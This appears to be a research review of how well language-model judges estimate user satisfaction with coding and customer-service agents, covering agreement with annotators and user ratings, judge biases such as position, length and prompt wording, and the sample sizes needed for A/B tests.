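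The annotators agreed on only 71% of the damage labels before discussion, so the question was hard for people too. But labelling more episodes wouldn't close the gap, because the model chose one label too often. In a comparison of two agents, this bias might affect both equally. It could also hide an improvement if the new version caused less damage but the judge had labelled most of the old version's damage as wasted effort.

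### Two very different rates from similar data

Tang and colleagues found about 5 episodes per 100 user messages in sessions where developers used an agent from the command line. More than two-thirds of those sessions came from the earlier release of Baumann and colleagues' dataset. The pushback prompt gives a rate of 46 per 100 messages in the later release, about nine times as high. The later release has about three times as many sessions, but the change in data is unlikely to explain much of the gap, since Tang and colleagues cite a rate of 41 per 100 from the earlier release.

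Most of the difference probably comes from what each method counts. The pushback prompt counts every message in which the user objects, including those where the user changes their mind or reports that something is still broken. The episode method can combine several objections into one episode, leaves out changes of mind when the agent did as it was told, and discards doubtful cases.

Both methods agreed reasonably well with human annotators, but each method's annotators applied that method's own definition. High agreement therefore doesn't mean that either figure measures how many users were dissatisfied. A company comparing two versions of its agent can avoid part of this problem by using the same definition for both, but its choice of definition still affects which improvements it can detect. For example, if a new version helped developers decide what they wanted at the start, they would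 change their minds less often later. The pushback rate would fall, but the episode rate might not change.

### Smaller checks by hand

Some projects use a model's labels as one step in building something else and check them more briefly. *UserSWE* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark in which coding agents work with simulated users. To make those users realistic, the researchers had a model label the messages in 20,859 sessions with a commercial coding assistant. The labels recorded whether the developer described the problem clearly or vaguely and whether they suggested a cause, correct or not. The researchers then read ten sessions from each category and agreed with the model every time.

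Perfect agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. If a quarter of the labels in a category were wrong, ten randomly chosen sessions would still contain no mistakes about 6% of the time, and the largest category has more than 7,000 sessions. Wu and colleagues also chose the sessions by the model's label. If they could see that label as they read, they may have accepted it in doubtful cases that they would have labelled differently on their own. In Baumann and colleagues' study, two annotators who worked separately disagreed on 11% of messages. The model's labels also describe how developers explain a problem, not whether they were satisfied.

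*UserSWE* also uses one model to check another. A judge model grades agents mainly on test results, and a second model reviews each decision before it takes effect. GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote 62% of Claude Opus 5's decisions, while Claude Opus 5 rewrote 25% of GPT-5.6 Sol's. GPT-5.6 Sol may have been the stricter reviewer, or Claude Opus 5 may have been the weaker judge, but we can't tell which from the rewrite rates alone. A second pass like the one Tang and colleagues used might likewise reject far more or far fewer records with a different model, so people still need to check a sample.

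In *SWE-WhatIf*, Kim, Wu and Kim (2026) used new agents to replay recorded sessions and a language model to simulate the original user. One author labelled 100 replays for mistakes by the simulated user, such as asking for work the real user never wanted. Claude Sonnet 5.5 agreed with those labels at a kappa of 0.65, and the researchers then used it to label the replays in their main test. Because only one person labelled the sample, it's impossible to tell whether 0.65 is close to the agreement two people would reach.

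The same paper includes a study in which 16 people supplied their own coding sessions. A language model searched each session for a message in which the participant had pushed back on the agent, so that the replay could start there, and found one for 6 of the 16. Participants marked 49% of the simulated replies "Sounds like me", 38% "Partly" and 13% "Not like me". They weren't asked whether the model had understood them correctly, though they could have judged that too.

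Those ratings concern imitation rather than satisfaction, and some participants complained only about the formal tone. Still, three participants said the simulated user kept insisting on something they would have let go. Even a model that has read someone's session closely can evidently misjudge how much a problem bothers them, and an outside human reader might make the same mistake.

### Reactions missing from the log

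Some sessions never reach a human reader. In Baumann and colleagues' dataset, a session's log becomes public only if the developer saves some of the work to the project, so sessions in which the developer abandoned everything are missing. The researchers calculated that if abandoned sessions made up 10% of the total and each scored zero, the average success score would fall from 73.2 to 65.9. At 30%, it would fall to 51.2. A company with its own complete logs would have those sessions, but often couldn't tell from the logs why the user left.

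Developers are also more likely to complain about some failures than others. Tang and colleagues expect them to complain when an agent breaks an explicit instruction or does more than they asked, but to fix a small coding mistake in the editor without mentioning it. If a new version of an agent followed instructions better but made more small mistakes, its users would complain less even if they spent more time repairing its code. The judge would then score the new version higher, and human annotators reading the same conversations would agree.

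## Checks against users' own ratings

Users know better than anyone whether they were satisfied, so their ratings are a more direct check on a judge than outside readers' opinions. Chen, Malhotra and colleagues (2025), in *How can we assess human-agent interactions?*, collected such ratings from people using the open-source coding agent OpenHands through a website. Whenever the agent finished a stretch of work, the chat window asked the user to rate its performance from one to five stars. If a user rated several stretches in one session, the researchers averaged the ratings. Users rated only about 5% of sessions, or 1,747 in total, and their mean rating was 4.07 stars.

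PULSE, a method of comparing versions of an agent, fills in missing user ratings with predictions. To find a good predictor, Chen and colleagues gave three language models the full record of each session and asked how satisfied the user had been. They told the models to consider the user's tone and how the conversation ended, but also whether the agent had solved the problem, so the prompt combined reaction judging with output judging. The correlation between the models' scores and the users' ratings was 0.22 for OpenAI's o3, 0.14 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.23 for Anthropic's Claude 4, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship.

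A random forest, a statistical model that averages many decision trees, did somewhat better, at 0.29. It used only 15 simple features of each session, such as the number of user messages and whether the agent had pushed code (sent it to the project's shared repository). Pushed code and the tone of the user's messages were the strongest predictors.

The forest still depended on a language model, GPT-5-mini, which read the user's messages and supplied nine of the 15 features, including the messages' tone and any signs that the agent had misunderstood the request. The forest then learned from real ratings how to weight the features. The comparison shows that the sessions contained information about satisfaction that the three language models' scores missed. It doesn't show that those models are worse at reading a session, because they had no example ratings to learn from.

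### What a correlation of 0.2 means for one session

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in ratings that a predictor accounts for. That share is 4% for a correlation of 0.2 and about 8% for 0.29.

The published error figures help translate this into stars. Chen and colleagues also tried a logistic regression, which had an average squared error of 1.39 and a correlation of 0.24 with users' ratings. A predictor's average squared error can't be smaller than (1 − r²) times the variance of the ratings, where r is its correlation with them, so the variance was at most about 1.48 and the standard deviation at most about 1.2 stars. If a judge with a correlation of 0.2 scores a session one standard deviation above its own average, the best estimate of the user's rating rises by at most about 0.24 stars, from 4.07 to 4.31.

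When users rated two sessions differently, the one with the higher judge score would also have the higher user rating about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This estimate assumes that scores and ratings follow bell curves.

The three language models also had larger squared errors, from 2.04 to 2.52, than the 1.48 at most that would come from always guessing 4.07. *LLM-Rubric* (2025) reports a similar result for conversations with AI assistants. A language model asked directly for overall satisfaction did worse than a constant guess, and the correlation was only about 0.2 even after the researchers adjusted its answers to each human judge's habits. For an A/B test, a large error is less worrying than a low correlation if the error comes from scoring every session too low, because it cancels out when the two versions are compared.

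The correlation is also lower because most ratings are high. When most people give four or five stars, a judge has to predict small differences among satisfied users, and some of those differences reflect how generously each person rates. Suppose a judge's scores would correlate at 0.5 with satisfaction across all users, but satisfaction varies only half as much among the users who give ratings. The same judge's correlation among those users would be about 0.28. This effect could fully explain the OpenHands correlation only if satisfaction varies far more among its other users than among those who give ratings.

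### Ratings in chat and customer service

Lin and colleagues had already tested their learned rubrics in 2024 against users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of Bing Copilot, Microsoft's chat assistant. They scored each method by weighted F1, which combines the share of each label's cases that a method finds with how often it is right when it assigns that label. GPT-4 scored 68.3 out of 100 without rubrics and 75.4 with rubrics learned from about 400 rated conversations. A much simpler regression trained on the same ratings scored 73.3. A reward model, which is trained to predict which answers people prefer, scored 52.7. Lin and colleagues suggest it did worse because its training reflects the preferences of people who weren't in the conversation.

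They also compared thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with classifiers that looked for thanks and complaints in users' messages. The ratings were more often positive and the messages more often negative, so a company could get a better impression of the same product by counting ratings than by counting messages.

Two customer service studies found closer agreement. Both come from Dimension Labs, a company whose software analyses customer conversations, so it has a commercial interest in the result. Hong and Potteiger (2026), in *Dimensionality in Satisfaction Ratings*, had GPT-4.1 estimate satisfaction from conversations at a consumer goods firm. The estimates correlated with customers' own ratings at 0.65. Potteiger (2026), in *What sentiment analysis can't see*, used GPT-5.4 on conversations at an online fundraising platform and found a correlation of 0.47.

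In the second study, about 91% of the customers who left a rating were satisfied, meaning they gave four or five stars. The model's estimates classified 91% of customers correctly, no better than calling every customer satisfied. The model identified 97% of the satisfied customers but only 31% of the dissatisfied ones. About half of the customers it flagged as dissatisfied actually were. These figures imply a kappa of about 0.34.

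Potteiger also had the same model label the tone of each customer's messages, much as the Google prompt does with developers' messages. Tone correlated with ratings at only 0.36, and negative labels were right 29% of the time. One customer wrote politely about a refund that wouldn't go through, thanked the agent, and then gave one star because the process was "too convoluted". A company that wants to know whether customers are satisfied should ask the judge that directly, rather than asking about tone.

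*Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* compared judges with 6,474 ratings that 90 people gave to individual answers while planning meals, gifts, trips and courses of study. General-purpose judges had correlations of 0.13 to 0.21 with these ratings. They saw the conversation up to the answer but not what the user wrote next, so the low correlations are stronger evidence about judging outputs than about judging reactions.

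| Study | What the judge scored | Ratings | Correlation with users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Coding sessions | 1,747 | 0.14 to 0.23 |
| *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* | Single answers, without the user's reply | 6,474 | 0.13 to 0.21 |
| Potteiger | Customer service conversations | 3,911 | 0.47 |
| Hong and Potteiger | Customer service conversations | 385 | 0.65 |

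The judges, prompts and customers all differed, so the table can't show why customer service did better. One plausible reason is that a customer usually brings one problem and often writes whether the answer helped, while a developer may bring several problems to one session and test the results in another window.

Single predictions can be much noisier than averages. In *LLM Predictive Scoring and Validation* (2026), GPT-4.1 predicted the ratings that 9,977 baseball fans gave their day at the ballpark on an 11-point scale, based on what they wrote about it. Two-thirds of the predictions were within one point, while daily trends in the predictions correlated with those in the fans' ratings at 0.92. The high correlation is encouraging for A/B tests, but the fans were writing specifically to describe their experience, and good and bad days at a ballpark may differ far more than two versions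 of an agent.

### Predicting what happens to the code

Some of the same OpenHands researchers later used outcomes instead of stars. In *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained small models, called critics, to predict whether a stretch of agent work would succeed. They measured success either by whether the project accepted the set of changes containing the work, or by code survival, the fraction of the agent's lines that remained in the final accepted version. Outcomes were about as scarce as ratings. Of roughly 152,000 stretches, 6% had a known acceptance result and 4% had a survival figure.

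The researchers measured accuracy as the chance that a critic scores a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, so guessing would score 0.5. The best critic reached 0.69 for survival and 0.64 for acceptance. Critics trained only on benchmark tasks, where automated tests determine success, scored 0.45 and 0.48, no better than guessing. The 0.69 may be slightly high by chance, because it was the best result from four ways of training on survival data, and the other three scored between 0.51 and 0.65 on the same test set.

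The critics are output judges because they read the agent's work rather than the user's reply. But to help train them, Wang and colleagues had o3 label each stretch of work, along with the user's next message if there was one, for 24 features. These included corrections, frustration and requests to undo the work. When a user asked the agent to remove or reverse something, the success rate measured by code survival was 13 percentage points lower. Part of that gap arises because an agent that carries out such a request deletes its own code. In general, the features predicted real outcomes more weakly than they predicted test results on benchmarks.

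### Why a judge can match readers and miss users

Language-model judges often appear much more accurate when they are checked against outside readers instead of users' own ratings. *Decoding Human-LLM Collaboration in Coding* (2025) used a language model to score satisfaction in coding chats and reported that manual reviews matched its scores in over 87% of cases. The reviewers looked for thanks, complaints and mentions of errors, which are also the most obvious cues for a model, so both can misjudge users who give none of these signs.

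Outside readers can agree more with a model than with one another. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), paid annotators read pairs of dialogues and chose the one they thought the user would find more satisfying. Their average kappa was 0.34 with two language-model judges but only 0.19 with each other. The researchers attribute much of the disagreement with the models to ties, which people declared far more often than the models did. Still, when annotators agree so little about what would satisfy a user, a model's moderate agreement with them may be weak evidence that it can judge that user's satisfaction.

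Sometimes the transcript doesn't contain what the user thought. *LLM Predictive Scoring and Validation* opens with a fan who gave her day a 10 but whose written comments led the model to predict a 5. People tend to write about what stood out, while a rating also covers everything that went smoothly. *The signal is the ceiling* (2026) argues that this gap limits any model, however capable. The same problem arises in coding, where Nam and colleagues' annotators marked some messages "Cannot Judge". Leaving those messages out makes agreement with readers look better, even though the users who wrote them still had an opinion.

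A judge may also apply a different standard from the user's. Hong and Potteiger read all 83 chats in which the model's rating and the customer's differed by at least two stars. In 23, the model scored too high because the assistant was polite and fluent, although it hadn't finished what the customer asked for. One customer asked where to buy a particular size of a product, and the assistant kept offering general guidance. The model predicted four stars, but the customer gave one. In another 29, the model scored too low because it marked the assistant down for leaving a problem unsolved, while the customer was happy to have reached someone who would deal with it.

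The 23 polished failures would be a serious problem in an A/B test. If a new version of an agent wrote more reassuring messages but finished fewer tasks, this judge could rate it higher while users preferred the old one. More data wouldn't correct such an error. Hong and Potteiger note that the correlation rises from 0.65 to 0.91 without the sessions of large disagreement, but removing the largest errors would improve any judge's correlation. They acknowledge that a company can't remove those sessions unless the judge can identify them itself.

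Ratings are noisy too. One customer in the same study called the assistant "very helpful", gave it one star and explained that they had just wanted to press something. In *Understand User Opinions of Large Language Models* (2025), people rated language models and answered interview questions about them. They were much more lenient in their ratings than in their answers, and the ratings correlated only weakly with the feelings a model found in the answers.

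People also use the scale differently. In the *Personalized* benchmark, predicting a user's ratings from their ratings of similar past answers, without a judge, gave a correlation of 0.33, higher than any general-purpose judge achieved. A judge that also had a summary of the user's past ratings and preferences reached 0.36. How generously each person rates matters less in an A/B test, because random assignment gives both versions a similar mix of strict and generous raters.

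The few users who leave ratings may differ from those who don't. At the consumer goods firm, 6% of sessions had a rating. The model's satisfaction estimates averaged 3.62 in those sessions and 2.91 in the others. If the estimates are roughly right, customers who left no rating were less happy, and the study checked the model mostly on satisfied customers. But part of the gap could come from errors in the model's estimates, which nobody could check on the unrated sessions, or from the mixture of chats and phone calls in the data.

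### Finding out which cause matters most

To measure the noise in ratings, a company could ask the same users to rate the same session twice, a day or so apart. Random noise weakens a correlation in a predictable way:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the ratings × reliability of the judge)

Reliability here means the correlation between two ratings, or two judge scores, of the same session. Suppose users' ratings had a reliability of 0.5 and the judge gave a session the same score every time. Even a perfect judge's scores would then correlate with users' ratings at only about 0.71. A measured correlation of 0.22, like o3's on OpenHands, would correspond to a true one of about 0.31, which is still weak. Noisy ratings alone could lower a perfect judge's correlation to 0.22 only if their reliability were about 0.05, so noise is unlikely to be the main cause of the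 low correlation.

A second experiment could show whether the transcript lacks the information needed to predict users' ratings. Outside readers would predict each user's rating from the same transcript the judge saw. If they did clearly better than the judge, the information was there, and a better prompt or model might extract it. If they did equally badly, the company could ask users to explain their ratings and check whether the reasons appear anywhere in the log.

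To learn about people who don't normally rate, the company could pay a random sample of users for ratings. The sample would need to include people who left after one message or abandoned the task, since an ordinary rating prompt probably misses many of them.

### Satisfaction and the quality of the work

A judge that predicted every rating perfectly would still measure approval, and people sometimes approve of work that hasn't solved their problem. One of the consumer goods firm's customers had applied for a free sample and heard nothing. The assistant gave them a case number and promised a reply within two working days. The customer gave the assistant five stars before they could know whether anyone would reply.

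Ratings of coding agents have the same weakness. OpenHands prompts developers for a star rating as soon as the agent stops, when they may have barely tried the code, so the rating can't reflect a bug that appears a week later. Wang and colleagues list late-discovered bugs among their reasons for distrusting ratings, along with accidental clicks and surface impressions. Chen and colleagues caution that ratings may not fully capture the quality of an agent's work, and recommend also measuring whether the agent resolved the issue.

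Ratings and test results can also favour different models. OpenHands users rated the agent higher with Claude Sonnet 4 than with GPT-5, although GPT-5 did better on six of the seven benchmarks that Chen and colleagues examined. This doesn't prove that users preferred worse work, because benchmarks have their own faults and users may have valued something the tests don't cover, such as how well the agent worked with them. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) found no statistically detectable difference in user satisfaction among the three leading consumer chat platforms, even though the model leading the benchmarks constantly changes. It suggests that design, style and price may now matter more to users than small gains in ability.

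Comparing each session's star rating with whether its code survived would show how often developers give five stars to code they later remove. Asking users to rate a session again after a month would also catch faults they had found but not yet fixed. Neither check would detect the billing function that rounds some amounts wrongly if nobody noticed the error, so someone would have to test the code to find it.

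## Experiments on the biases of language-model judges

Comparing a judge's labels with those of readers or users shows how often the judge is wrong, but rarely why. To find out why, researchers change one thing at a time, such as the order of two answers or the wording of the instructions, and check whether the label changes. The largest such experiments are on output judging, so some of the biases they measured may not affect a judge that reads users' reactions.

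### Agreement and repeatability

In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) used three benchmarks to collect about 541,000 judgments from 21 language models asked to choose the better of two answers. MT-Bench records which answer people preferred, JudgeBench records which answer was objectively correct, and RewardBench pairs a good answer with a rejected one.

On MT-Bench, the judges chose the same answer as people 79% to 85% of the time, but their kappas were only between 0.38 and 0.51. Chance agreement, which Norman and colleagues give as the reason for the gap, can explain only part of it. With three possible labels (either answer or a tie), chance agreement would be about a third, so 85% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.78. The percentages leave out comparisons that people called a tie, while kappa presumably includes them, so ties probably account for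 much of the gap. A company that checks a reaction judge only on clear-cut messages would also get a misleadingly high figure.

The ranking of the judges also depended on the benchmark. Llama 3.3 70B came 5th on MT-Bench but 20th on JudgeBench, while MiniMax M2.7 came 17th on MT-Bench and 5th on JudgeBench. Ranks shift easily on MT-Bench because the judges' kappas are close together. On JudgeBench the differences were large, from 0.27 for the worst judge to 0.88 for the best. A judge can therefore match people's preferences about as well as other judges do and still be much worse at recognising correct answers. Judging reactions takes a somewhat different skill from either of these, so a company has to compare candidates on its own labelled messages.

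Repeatability was a poor guide to bias too. Norman and colleagues ran 16 of the judges several times on the same comparisons. Qwen 3 8B was the most consistent, scoring 0.992 out of 1, but it also had the strongest bias towards one position. A judge that always chose the first answer would be perfectly repeatable, so running a judge twice can't reveal this kind of error.

### Order of presentation

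A judge has position bias if its choice between two answers depends on which one comes first. The usual test presents every pair in both orders, so an unbiased judge should pick each position half the time. Norman and colleagues measured how far each judge's rate was from 50%. The gap was 19 percentage points for Qwen 3 8B and 12.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but only 0.2 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.4 for Claude Opus 4.6.

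Position bias arises because a prompt has to put one answer before the other, and even a slight preference for one position can decide a close comparison. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) cites a study of twelve judges in which the bias was strongest when the two answers were close in quality, as the outputs of two versions of the same agent often are.

More accurate judges are less prone to favoring an answer because of its position. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared eight judges on four datasets. On a dataset of deliberately tricky comparisons, reversing the order of the answers changed 32% of verdicts from Qwen3 1.7B, the smallest judge, and 12% to 15% of verdicts from four MiniMax models. Running every comparison in both orders and combining the verdicts cancels the advantage of position, but requires twice as many judgments.

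### Length

A judge has length bias if extra text raises an answer's score without improving the answer. Longer answers are often more thorough, so a model can learn to treat length as a sign of quality. People also tend to choose longer answers, and did so in about 70% of usable comparisons in the MT-Bench votes that Bellibatlu and colleagues used.

Norman and colleagues found almost no length bias on the same benchmark. The correlation between the difference in length and the judge's choice was below 0.011 for every judge. This result is hard to reconcile with the people's votes. If people choose the longer answer 70% of the time and a judge agrees with them 85% of the time, the judge must choose the longer answer at least 55% of the time, which should produce a noticeable correlation.

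Yang and colleagues tested for bias more directly by padding answers with harmless filler. The filler adds no information, so any effect it has is a bias. They measured an effect of 0.547 for Qwen3 1.7B and about 0.13 for the MiniMax judges, so the better judges were still biased, but much less.

### Preference for the judge's own model family

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour text from its own model or from related models by the same developer. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites research that links this tendency to familiarity. A language model assigns a high probability to text that resembles its own output, which may raise the score it gives. But a judge may also rate these models' answers highly because they are better, so a fair test has to compare its verdict with other judges' verdicts on the same answer.

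*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) tested language models as judges of answers to medical questions, including their own. Every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges ranked it. Hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of the bias, so most of it must come from the text itself.

Other tests found little or no self-preference. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), two judges gave their own model families win rates 3.8 and 2.6 percentage points higher than other judges did, while a third gave its own family a win rate 2.8 points lower. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found no significant self-preference for any model family after correcting for human ratings of the same answers. *CAREBench* (2026) found no strong pattern of self-preference when leading models graded responses for child safety. The size of the bias may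 depend on the task and the judge, so a company can't use a result from a medical task to predict how its own judge will behave.

### Prompt wording

Bellibatlu and colleagues gave 25 judges 880 items, each with two instructions that asked the same question in different words. One pair was "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?" They also repeated each prompt unchanged, because a judge can disagree with itself even when nothing has changed:

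cost of rewording = agreement between identical prompts − agreement between reworded prompts

Claude Haiku gave a summary the same coherence rating 99.8% of the time when the prompt was repeated exactly, but 79.2% of the time when the wording changed.

Two of the four tasks resemble reaction judging because the judge labels one item alone. The average loss was 18.1 points for rating coherence from 1 to 5 and 5.7 points for answering yes-or-no questions about facts. For the two tasks that involved choosing between two texts, the losses were 4.5 and 3.4 points. A five-point scale leaves more room for inconsistent ratings, but coherence remained the least stable task even when the researchers reduced the ratings to two categories. A satisfied-or-not label is probably more stable than a fine-grained score, though these tasks differed in subject as well as in scale.

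*Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Subasic, Levert and colleagues, 2026) tested five wordings of each prompt on five models. Repeated runs of the same prompt agreed with a kappa of 0.89. Across wordings, the average kappa fell to 0.69 for judging whether an answer stuck to its evidence and 0.26 for judging the overall quality of a dialogue. Human annotators given the same reworded instructions reached 0.80.

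Rewording the judge's prompt sometimes changed which model ranked best. When judges graded the correctness of factual answers, models changed places in 43% of comparisons between wordings, but in one dialogue test the ranking never changed. The researchers used only 100 examples per task, so a few verdicts could make nearly tied models swap places. No wording made judges agree with people much more than the others did, which suggests that rewording changes which mistakes a judge makes more than how many it makes.

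*Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) comes closer to reaction judging because its judge labelled whole conversations. The researchers changed the output format and told the judge to give its evidence and reasons before its verdict. The judge gave the same verdict as before in 275 of 299 conversations (92%), and the changed verdicts followed no clear pattern. Agreement between that judge and other models was lower, at 77% to 90%. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a second wording reversed the preferred answer in 5 of 20 cases, so one stable result doesn't show that verdicts will stay the same under other prompt changes.

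### Replacing the judge or adding more judges

Companies also replace the model behind a judge, sometimes without knowing it, because developers can update a hosted model unannounced. Yang and colleagues compared neighbouring models among four sizes of Qwen3 and four releases of MiniMax. Only two of their 18 comparisons showed a clear improvement, both between the smallest Qwen3 and the next size up. Neighbouring MiniMax releases differed in accuracy by at most 2.2 percentage points.

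Two judges that are each right 80% of the time could still disagree on up to 40% of messages if they made different mistakes. A company's satisfaction score could therefore jump when it replaces the judge, even if its agent and users stay the same. An A/B test avoids this problem if the same judge labels both versions. If the judge changed between March and June, the company would need to relabel the March sessions with the new judge before comparing the two months' scores.

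A majority vote among several judges would remove many errors if the judges made them independently. Yang and colleagues had the same model vote several times and found that its errors were highly correlated, at 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax, where 1 means that the votes are always right or wrong together. If each vote is right 80% of the time, a majority of five independent votes would be right 94% of the time. With an error correlation of 0.7, the formula that best matched their results gives only 81%.

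Juries of different models also did worse than independent votes would have. Bellibatlu and colleagues cite an estimate that nine leading judges from seven model families provided only about two votes' worth of independent information.

Varying the prompt may help more. Subasic and colleagues averaged the scores from five wordings of the prompt, which raised the correlation with human scores to about 0.55, compared with 0.44 to 0.49 for the best single wording. They acknowledge that asking the same question five times might have produced part of this gain.

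### Whether the judge notices a real change

A judge that called every user satisfied would pass all the stability tests above. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) therefore tested whether a judge changes its verdict when it should, as well as whether it otherwise keeps it.

Researchers edited scientific claims and asked seven language-model judges to grade whether each claim went further than its evidence. Some edits changed only the formatting, style or word order. Others changed the claim's meaning, for example by extending a finding about one region to all regions. The researchers kept an edit only if at least two of three human annotators confirmed its effect.

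On average, the judges changed their verdict after only 31.9% of the real changes, compared with 5.5% of the cosmetic edits. The best judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, responded to 56% of the real changes. These figures depend on the cut-off used to turn the judges' graded scores into verdicts. The researchers chose it so that at least 90% of cosmetic edits left the verdict unchanged. A looser cut-off would catch more real changes but cause more false alarms. Even with the strict one, a real change was almost six times as likely as a cosmetic edit to alter the verdict, so the judges did respond to the right property, though weakly.

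The judges did worst with small words that affect how certain a claim sounds. When an edit removed a hedge such as "may", the verdict changed only 21% of the time, compared with 44.5% when the edit strengthened a word of quantity. Users' messages often depend on words like these. A developer who writes "that mostly works" still has a problem, unlike one who writes "that works". The experiment used only scientific claims, so it is uncertain whether judges overlook such differences in follow-up messages.

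### The same dialogue with and without the user's follow-up

In an older experiment, Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke (2024, *Rethinking the Evaluation of Dialogue Systems*) used 100 exchanges in which one person asked for a film and another recommended one. Crowdworkers and GPT-3.5 rated each recommendation from 0 to 100. For some ratings they saw only the request and the recommendation, and for others they also saw the requester's reaction in the next message.

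Crowdworkers' ratings of usefulness changed the most when they saw the user's follow-up message, with the median falling from 70 to 56. Without the follow-up, they rated a recommendation as useful if it matched the request, but the follow-up might reveal that the user had already seen the film. Median relevance fell less, from 71 to 65, and median interestingness rose from 37 to 50, so the follow-up didn't simply make raters harsher.

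The researchers also compared the ratings with two experts' judgments of user satisfaction. When raters saw the user's follow-up, the correlation with the experts' judgments rose from 0.55 to 0.66 for crowdworkers' usefulness ratings and fell from 0.45 to 0.41 for GPT-3.5's. With 100 exchanges, differences of this size could be due to chance, and GPT-3.5 is far weaker than current models. The experiment is mainly useful as a design that a company could repeat with a current judge and users' own ratings, to find out how much the reaction adds to the judge's accuracy.

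The follow-up also led some raters to give high relevance scores to recommendations that didn't fit the request but that the person accepted, and low scores to fitting ones that the person disliked. This is a fault when measuring relevance, but a judge of user satisfaction should score this way.

### Which biases affect reaction judging

The table separates a judge that reads only the user's message from one that also reads the agent's work. "Inferred" means the conclusion follows from experiments on output judging or from how reaction judging works.

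| Source of error | Judge reads only the user's message | Judge also reads the agent's work | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of two answers | Absent | Absent, unless the judge compares two sessions | Inferred |
| Prompt wording | Present | Present | Tested on outputs and whole conversations, inferred for reactions |
| Replacing the judge | Present | Present | Tested on outputs, partly tested on coding sessions |
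| Length of the agent's answer | Absent | Possible | Inferred |
| Preference for the judge's own family | Unlikely | Possible | Inferred |
| The agent's claim of success | Absent, unless the user repeats it | Possible | Partly observed in customer service |

Position bias returns if a company gives the judge one session from each version and asks which user was happier. The company can easily avoid this by having the judge label each session separately.

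Self-preference matters most when the two versions use models from different developers. In Cursor's search-tool test, both groups had the same model, so any preference for that model's text would have raised both scores about equally. A test comparing a Claude agent with a GPT agent would be more vulnerable, because a GPT judge that read their work might favour the GPT agent. Baumann and colleagues used a Claude model to score sessions, most of them with Claude Code. The model's average score was slightly below the human annotators', so there is no sign that self-preference inflated the results. However, that comparison was not designed to detect self-preference.

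An agent's closing summary can also mislead a judge, much as polite, fluent replies earned high scores for unfinished work in Hong and Potteiger's customer service chats. A company could remove the summaries but keep the user's requests and the record of the agent's actions, which would still give the judge most of the context it needs to interpret a message like "The header is blue".

Length might also matter when a judge reads only the user's message. Chen, Chen and colleagues found that judges graded longer sentences slightly higher even with no other answer to compare, with correlations of 0.03 to 0.11 between length and grade. The effect could be different for complaints, which may get longer as users become more frustrated.

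Sarcasm, politeness and language can lead a judge to misread users' reactions, a problem that experiments on the agent's answers don't address. "Great, now nothing compiles" contains praise but reports a failure, and a polite user may phrase the same complaint as a question. Norman and colleagues used only English benchmarks and warn against applying their results to other languages. In an A/B test, these misreadings mostly make differences between the versions harder to detect, but they bias the comparison if one version changes how people write. For example, a more formal agent might get politer complaints.

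A company could check for these problems by editing real follow-up messages, as Chen, Chen and colleagues did with scientific claims. It could rewrite a complaint politely, sarcastically and in another language to see whether the label stays the same, and change "that works" to "that mostly works" to see whether the label changes. People would have to confirm that each rewrite kept or changed the meaning as intended. Running the test separately on messages sent to each version of the AI would show whether the judge makes more mistakes with one of them.

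## When a noisy judge still picks the better version

An A/B test compares the judge's average score for each version, so a judge can be wrong about many conversations and still show which version is better. Suppose version A of an agent satisfies 70% of its users and version B satisfies 73%. The judge correctly labels 85% of satisfied users (its sensitivity) and 70% of dissatisfied users (its specificity), so it gets about one conversation in five wrong.

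A version's score is the share of its users whom the judge labels satisfied, correctly or not:

score = satisfied share × sensitivity + dissatisfied share × (1 − specificity)

version A: 0.70 × 0.85 + 0.30 × 0.30 = 68.5%

version B: 0.73 × 0.85 + 0.27 × 0.30 = 70.15%

Version B still scores higher, but its lead has shrunk from 3 points to 1.65. A satisfied user has an 85% chance of a favourable label and a dissatisfied user has a 30% chance, so turning 100 dissatisfied users into satisfied ones adds only 55 favourable labels on average. For any judge that makes each kind of mistake equally often with both versions:

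observed difference = true difference × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Statisticians call the factor in brackets Youden's J. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) derives the same relation for language-model judges. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge whose labels are unrelated to satisfaction, such as one that labels everyone satisfied. If J is above 0, the expected difference has the same sign as the true difference, and with enough conversations the better version will almost certainly score higher.

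### How many more conversations a noisy judge needs

A smaller difference is harder to tell from chance. A common rule of thumb gives the number of conversations each version needs for an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level:

conversations per version ≈ 16 × score × (1 − score) / difference²

Here "score" is the average of the two versions' scores. If the company knew how every user felt, it would need about 3,600 conversations per version to detect the gap between 70% and 73%. With the judge's labels, it needs about 12,500. The table applies the same rule to judges from earlier sections.

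| Judge | Sensitivity | Specificity | J | Observed gap | Conversations per version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect judge | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3.0 points | 3,600 |
| Hassan: rewording rule | 0.97 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 1.95 points | 7,100 |
| Baumann and colleagues: pushback prompt, if both rates equal its 79% accuracy | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 1.74 points | 12,400 |
| Example above | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 1.65 points | 12,500 |
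| Potteiger: satisfaction estimates | 0.97 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.84 points | 22,200 |

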